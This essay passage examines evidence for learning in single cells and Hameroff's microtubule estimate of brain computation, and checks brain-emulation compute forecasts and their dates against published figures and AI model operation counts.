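Beatrice Gelber, a psychologist who began training paramecia at Indiana University around 1950, ran the best-known experiments. She repeatedly lowered a wire into a culture for 15 seconds and coated it with bacteria on every third trial. Afterwards more paramecia clung to the wire, even when it was clean. Untrained paramecia did not do this, nor did a group exposed only to the clean wire. In later experiments she found that the effect lasted 3 hours if she spaced out the training sessions, and eventually up to 12 hours.

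Gelber's critics argued that bacteria left in the water near the wire had attracted the cells. She replied that she stirred the water between trials. Katz and Deterline later reproduced her main result but found that vigorous stirring just before the final test abolished it. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021), Gershman, Balbi and colleagues conclude that Gelber had convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning, in which an organism learns that one stimulus predicts another. They suggest that stirring broke the link between wire and food, which is known to weaken conditioned responses in animals.

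Brette is less persuaded, with good reason, because Katz and Deterline also got Gelber's effect when they ran the entire experiment in the dark, where the paramecia had no apparent way to recognise the wire from a distance. He thinks feeding probably makes the cells less active and more likely to stick to surfaces. Gershman and colleagues offer an explanation for the stirring result but do not address the result in the dark, so Gelber's work remains weak evidence of learning.

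A study from the 1970s at Mankato State University holds up better. Todd Hennessey and two colleagues played paramecia a four-second tone and gave them an electric shock during its last two seconds. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* reports that after two or three sessions, about half or more of the cells performed the avoiding reaction to the tone alone, and could still do so 24 hours later. The response faded after repeated tones without a shock, and the cells could tell a 300-hertz tone from a 500-hertz one. Residual food cannot explain these results. Brette accepts the study as a documented case of learning, though other attempts to condition such cells with shock or heat have failed. The Scientist quotes Gershman as saying that the idea of single-cell learning "still doesn't go down well" with some Paramecium biologists.

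Stentor, a trumpet-shaped relative of the paramecium, contracts when jolted but stops responding after repeated harmless jolts, a simple form of learning called habituation. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) tested drugs that block the production of new proteins. Such drugs tend to impair lasting memory in animals, but Stentor habituated faster with them. Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery* links the learning to calcium signals and to CaMKII, the enzyme that Hameroff and Penrose think writes information onto tubulins. This overlaps with their theory, but CaMKII attaches phosphate groups to many proteins, and the memory could as easily lie in the receptors that detect the jolt. Gershman's group has since reported associative learning in Stentor. He told Refractor that the result surprised him because the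 earlier evidence from other single-celled organisms was controversial.

If single cells learn, they must store memories inside themselves, and neurons may have inherited this ability. Gershman and colleagues mention evidence that individual Purkinje cells, a type of neuron in the cerebellum, can store the time between a signal and the puff of air that follows it. They also estimate that computing with molecules inside a cell would use about 10^13 times less energy than computing with impulses between cells. They suggest that the memories could be stored in RNA or in chemical tags on DNA and the proteins it winds around. Scientific American gives a longer list of candidates that includes the cytoskeleton.

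So Hameroff may well be right that neurons store information outside their synapses. This would raise estimates of the brain's memory much more than estimates of its speed, because a chemical tag that a cell sets once and keeps for a day adds almost nothing to a count of operations per second.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A test would need to interfere with microtubules and measure something other than swimming. Using Hennessey's conditioning, an experimenter could train paramecia to expect a shock after a tone, hold them in place with electrodes as Elices's group did, and record their voltage when the tone sounds. The electrical impulse comes before the cilia reverse, so it would reveal the learned response even in a cell that cannot swim.

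The experimenter would then give some trained cells a drug that disrupts microtubules in the cell body. Microtubules in finished cilia are generally more resistant to such drugs, so the calcium channels there should stay in place. To rule out general damage, the treated cells would have to fire normally when touched. The test would also have to follow within minutes, before disrupted transport cut the supply of new channels to the membrane. If the treated cells still fired at the tone, neither the memory nor the response would depend on intact microtubules in the cell body. If they stopped responding to the tone but still reacted to touch, Hameroff would have his first good evidence that a paramecium's microtubules do more than hold it together and move it.

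Even that result would not test the figure of 10^16, because a microtubule could store a memory without switching quickly. To support the figure, someone would have to slow the tubulins' switching while leaving the microtubules intact, and find that the cell performed worse.

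## From operation counts to dates: the Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap and other forecasters

Hameroff claims that his count postpones brain equivalence, the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as a brain, but he does not say until when. He writes in his memoir that it pushed the target "far into the future", and he said on Skeptiko that it moved the goalpost "way, way downstream". He estimates that the brain performs 10^27 operations per second, compared with the estimate of 10^16 that he attributes to AI researchers. Closing that gap would take eleven tenfold increases in computer speed.

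Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) measured the pace of improvement and also considered the microtubule argument. The report grew out of a May 2007 workshop at Oxford on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in detail and running a software copy of it. From historical prices, they calculated the decade time, the number of years in which the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold. It was 3.7 years for supercomputers and 6.4 for commodity computers. Eleven tenfold increases would take 41 years on the first trend and 70 on the second, so "far into the future" is a fair description if Hameroff has the right target.

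### How fine-grained an emulation has to be

An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal processes as well as its outward behaviour, so the computing it needs depends on how much detail it has to represent. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail. An emulation at level 4 represents neurons that fire and synapses that change strength. Level 5 adds the currents and voltages across the cell membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell. Level 8 adds the states of protein complexes, level 10 adds single molecules, and level 11 adds quantum interactions.

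How much detail a brain emulation needs depends on what the Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap calls scale separation. Software can emulate an old computer by copying its bits and ignoring the exact currents in its circuits, because small variations in current do not change the result. Turbulent water can't be simplified this way, because the smallest eddies affect the largest. If a neuron resembles the computer in this respect, an emulation can leave out tubulins, whether or not they switch. Hameroff's timeline holds only if what the brain does depends on the states of individual tubulins.

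An informal poll at the workshop produced a rough consensus for levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought that at least the first emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence about microtubules. The report lists thirteen participants, including Merkle but not Hameroff.

For levels 4, 5 and 6, the range the workshop favoured, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) respectively. For level 8 they multiply 10^20 protein states by 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, which gives 10^27. Hameroff's figure is therefore only a hundred times the top of the workshop's range for emulation, a difference equal to the time computing power takes to grow a hundredfold. It looks extravagant mainly when compared with estimates of what AI needs, because an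 AI system does not have to copy the inside of a cell.

### How Sandberg and Bostrom treat microtubules

In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom list Tuszynski's 10^28 FLOPS alongside the neuron-level estimates by Moravec, Merkle and Kurzweil. Tuszynski's figure is the largest, 100,000 times the next largest, 10^23, which comes from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who counted protein molecules. They do not list Hameroff's own total.

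Sandberg and Bostrom discuss microtubules under the heading "Quantum computation", and much of the discussion is about how long quantum states could survive in the brain. They cite the physicist Max Tegmark, who calculated in 2000 that decoherence, the destruction of a quantum state by contact with its surroundings, takes 10^-20 to 10^-13 seconds for microtubules and for the charged atoms in a firing neuron. Orch OR needs states that last about 25 milliseconds, at least 250 billion times longer. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in 2002 that the cell may have ways of protecting the states. Sandberg and Bostrom were not persuaded, and found no evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry.

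This dispute does not affect the count of 10^27, but it affects the kind of computer an emulation would need. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain contains 10^16 microtubules. If each held one quantum bit and all of them acted together, a conventional computer would need 2^(10^16) bits to keep track of them, which is physically impossible. If only the microtubules within each neuron acted together, the emulation would need 10^11 linked quantum computers with 130,000 quantum bits each.

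Their own inputs do not give 10^16 microtubules. They assume 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre of cross-section, an average length of 769 micrometres, and that neurons make up a thirtieth of the brain's volume. Another passage in the report implies a brain volume of 1.4 × 10^15 cubic micrometres. The calculation should be:

1.4 × 10^15 ÷ 30 × 7.1 ÷ 769 ≈ 4 × 10^11 microtubules.

That is about 23,000 times fewer. Multiplying the whole brain's volume by 7.1 gives almost exactly 10^16, so they probably forgot to take the thirtieth and to divide by the length. The correction makes no difference if all the microtubules act together, because 2^(4 × 10^11) bits are just as impossible. But it changes the conclusion completely if the microtubules act together only within each neuron, because each neuron would have about four of them, and a laptop can easily simulate four quantum bits. Hameroff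 would reject the premise that each microtubule is one quantum bit, though, since in Orch OR each tubulin is one.

The same inputs can be used to check Hameroff's tubulin count. They imply 3.3 × 10^14 micrometres of microtubule in the brain. At about 1,600 tubulins per micrometre, each of 10^11 neurons would have about 5 million tubulins, half of Hameroff's 1998 figure and nearly 200 times below his 2014 figure of a billion. A thirtieth of the brain is probably too small a share for neurons with all their branches. But even if microtubules filled the whole brain at this density, each neuron would have only 160 million tubulins. At the 2014 switching rate of 10 megahertz, these two counts give a total for the brain of between 5 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^26 operations per second.

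Sandberg and Bostrom also object that if there were so much computing capacity inside each neuron, a large brain would seem unnecessary, especially since neurons use a lot of energy. If each neuron performed 10^16 operations per second, an animal that could use even a small part of that would seem to gain little from growing billions more neurons.

A human brain has about a thousand times as many synapses as a mouse's, but human senses and muscles are not a thousand times as complicated. This weakens one reply Hameroff could make, that animals need many neurons anyway to gather signals from the senses and control the muscles. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also contain microtubules, as do cells elsewhere in the body, so his formula would assign great computing power to the liver too. These arguments are about plausibility and aren't based on measurements of what tubulin does.

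### When a computer would reach 10^27

Sandberg and Bostrom calculate the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing for each level of emulation, assuming that computers keep improving at the historical rate. Level 4, which needs 10^18 FLOPS, becomes affordable in 2019 on the supercomputer trend and in 2042 on the commodity trend. Level 8, which needs 10^27, becomes affordable in 2052 and 2100, respectively. Tuszynski's 10^28 is ten orders of magnitude above level 4, so the same trends would reach it in about 2056 and 2106.

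The supercomputer dates are too early. They appear to start from Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that passed 10^15 FLOPS in 2008 but cost about $100 million. A million dollars would have bought a hundredth of that power, so the dates should be about seven years later, the time needed for two tenfold increases.

| Operations per second | Supercomputer trend, as published | Supercomputer trend, corrected to $1 million | Commodity trend |
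|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 |
| 10^26 | 2048 | 2056 | 2093 |
| 10^27 | 2052 | 2060 | 2100 |
| 10^28 | 2056 (extrapolated) | 2063 | 2106 (extrapolated) |

Prices in 2020 support the correction. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives about 10^14 FLOPS for a $10,000 graphics chip and 4 × 10^17 for Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion. A million dollars bought about 10^16 FLOPS in bare chips, or 4 × 10^14 as a share of Fugaku. Both figures fall between the 2020 predictions of the commodity trend, 3 × 10^14, and the corrected supercomputer trend, 2 × 10^16. The published supercomputer dates imply nearly 2 × 10^18 FLOPS per million dollars, far above both figures.

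Carlsmith also noticed that Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs for level 4 (10^15 connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second) multiply to 10^19, not the 10^18 they give. Correcting this further delays level 4 by the time computing power takes to grow tenfold, but doesn't change the dates for 10^27.

Dates as distant as 2060 or 2100 deserve little trust in any case. According to a 2004 study that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, heat would become the main obstacle for very large computers, and existing technology would probably end up between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS. Hameroff's figure is a million times the top of that range, so a machine that reached it would probably need a different technology, such as reversible logic.

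These dates also depend on counting a tubulin switch as a floating-point operation. Sandberg and Bostrom label Tuszynski's estimate level 10, the level of single molecules, yet they estimate that a level 10 emulation would need 10^43 FLOPS, 10^15 times his figure. Such an emulation would follow all 10^25 molecules in the brain and update each one 10^15 times per second, at 1,000 operations per update. Tuszynski counted only changes of state in one kind of protein.

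If those changes are all that matters, an emulation could skip the molecular physics and run the microtubule automaton directly. Adding up the forces from a tubulin's six neighbours takes about a dozen arithmetic operations, so reproducing 10^27 tubulin switches per second would require roughly 10^28 FLOPS on an ordinary computer. Purpose-built circuits could do this with far simpler operations.

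### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil responded to the microtubule argument in 2005 that he saw little evidence that microtubules compute, and that successful models of brain regions did not include them. Lloyd Watts's simulation of human hearing, for example, used far less computation than the networks of neurons it imitated. Kurzweil added that if the brain turned out to be a quantum computer, this would only prove that such computers are possible, and engineers could build their own. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, according to The New Atlantis, he said that a machine would not need quantum computing to pass the Turing test, which requires being taken for a human in conversation.

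He also argued that the delay would be short even if he was wrong about microtubules. He calculated that if they made neurons a thousand times as complex, computers would match the brain about nine years later. A factor of a million would add 17 years, and a factor of a billion would add 24. Each further factor of a thousand adds fewer years than the last because he assumed that progress in computing would speed up.

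Hameroff's 10^27 exceeds 10^16 by a factor of a hundred billion, more than the largest case Kurzweil considered. Continuing Kurzweil's series gives a delay of a little under 30 years, compared with 41 years on the supercomputer trend. Prices in 2020 favour the longer delay, because a dollar bought no more computing power than steady growth on that trend predicts, and so they show no sign of the acceleration Kurzweil relied on. He was right, however, that even an enormous factor adds only decades as long as exponential growth continues.

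### Carlsmith's estimate and what it leaves out

Carlsmith, writing for Open Philanthropy, asked how many FLOPS would be enough to perform any task the human brain can, given the right software. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and he put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. Hameroff's figure is a million times higher than 10^21.

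But Carlsmith reached this view without examining Hameroff's hypothesis. In his notes he lists quantum effects and classical activity in microtubules among the mechanisms he does not discuss. He also acknowledges that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. His argument from the Landauer limit does apply to microtubules, but he did not consider it conclusive, and it does not rule out reversible switching.

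In his survey of earlier estimates, Carlsmith gives Tuszynski's as 10^21 FLOPS, ten million times lower than the 10^28 in Tuszynski's own paper. This looks like a slip. The lower figure makes the tubulin-level estimate appear to be at the edge of the plausible range, when it is far outside it.

Carlsmith makes a more general objection that also applies to Hameroff. The brain performs many kinds of operation, such as opening an ion channel or receiving a signal at a synapse, and anyone who counts one kind has to say why it matters. "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it," he writes. The same problem arises with computers. Nvidia's V100, the $10,000 chip in Carlsmith's price comparison, has about 21 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about 1.5 billion times per second. Applying Hameroff's formula to its transistors would give 3 × 10^19 operations per second, 300,000 times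 the 10^14 FLOPS the chip delivers.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, drew on his analysis to forecast when training advanced AI systems would become feasible. She focused on training because it takes much more computing than running the finished system. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions took about 10^19 operations to train and needs about 10^10 to label a picture. The brain estimates he supplied for her forecast do not include any computing that microtubules might add.

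### Testing the link with AI

Science 2.0's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Expectations* discusses a review by Penrose and Hameroff and suggests that, if the brain computes at a finer scale than the neuron, we might be far from having the necessary computing power. That conclusion holds only if a machine must match the brain's operation count to match its abilities, and AI now offers a way to test this assumption. In 2020, Carlsmith illustrated human ability with tasks that included solving a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score on the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. As of late 2026, leading AI models write complex software and solve mathematical problems well beyond the Putnam.

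They do so with far fewer than 10^27 operations per second. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so the figures here are a generous estimate. For each token, which is a word or piece of a word, a language model performs roughly two operations per parameter it uses. Parameters are the numbers adjusted in training. If a model used ten trillion parameters for every token and wrote 100 tokens per second, it would perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second. That is within the range of neuron-level estimates, but Hameroff's figure is 500 billion times higher. Counting each arithmetic operation as 10,000 tubulin switches reduces the gap to a factor of 50 million. Even then, a thousand copies working together would fall short by a factor of 50,000.

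Nobody could have bought 10^27 FLOPS of computing power. At the 2020 price of $10,000 for a chip that runs at 10^14 FLOPS, it would have taken ten trillion chips and cost about a thousand times the world's annual economic output.

Training figures are easy to confuse with Hameroff's because developers state a total number of operations, while his figure is a rate. By his count, a training run of 10^27 operations would equal one second of brain activity, and a person's brain would have performed about 6 × 10^35 operations by the age of 20. A neuron-level estimate of 10^15 operations per second gives about 6 × 10^23 over the same 20 years, less than a thousandth of the training run's total.

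Hameroff's best reply may be that the brain's extra computing lets people learn from much less material. A child learns to speak after hearing a tiny fraction of the words that a language model trains on. Hameroff would need evidence that tubulins contribute to this efficiency. The argument would also apply only to the abilities that machines still lack, since they already program and do mathematics with far fewer than 10^27 operations per second.

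The success of AI doesn't show that tubulins don't compute. A brain might use 10^27 switches for work that a computer does in some other way with 10^15 operations. That difference doesn't matter for forecasting what AI will be able to do, but it could be decisive for emulation, because a copy of a particular person's brain has to include whatever that brain uses. If some of the person's memories are stored in tubulin states, the copy needs those states.

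Hameroff's later theory of consciousness raises a further difficulty for his timeline. In his memoir, he recalls being asked how computation in microtubules would explain feelings such as love or pain, and having no answer. He later turned to Orch OR, in which consciousness involves influences that no computation can reproduce. If the theory is right, a conventional computer would not become conscious at 10^27 operations per second or any other speed, so the figure cannot date the arrival of conscious machines.
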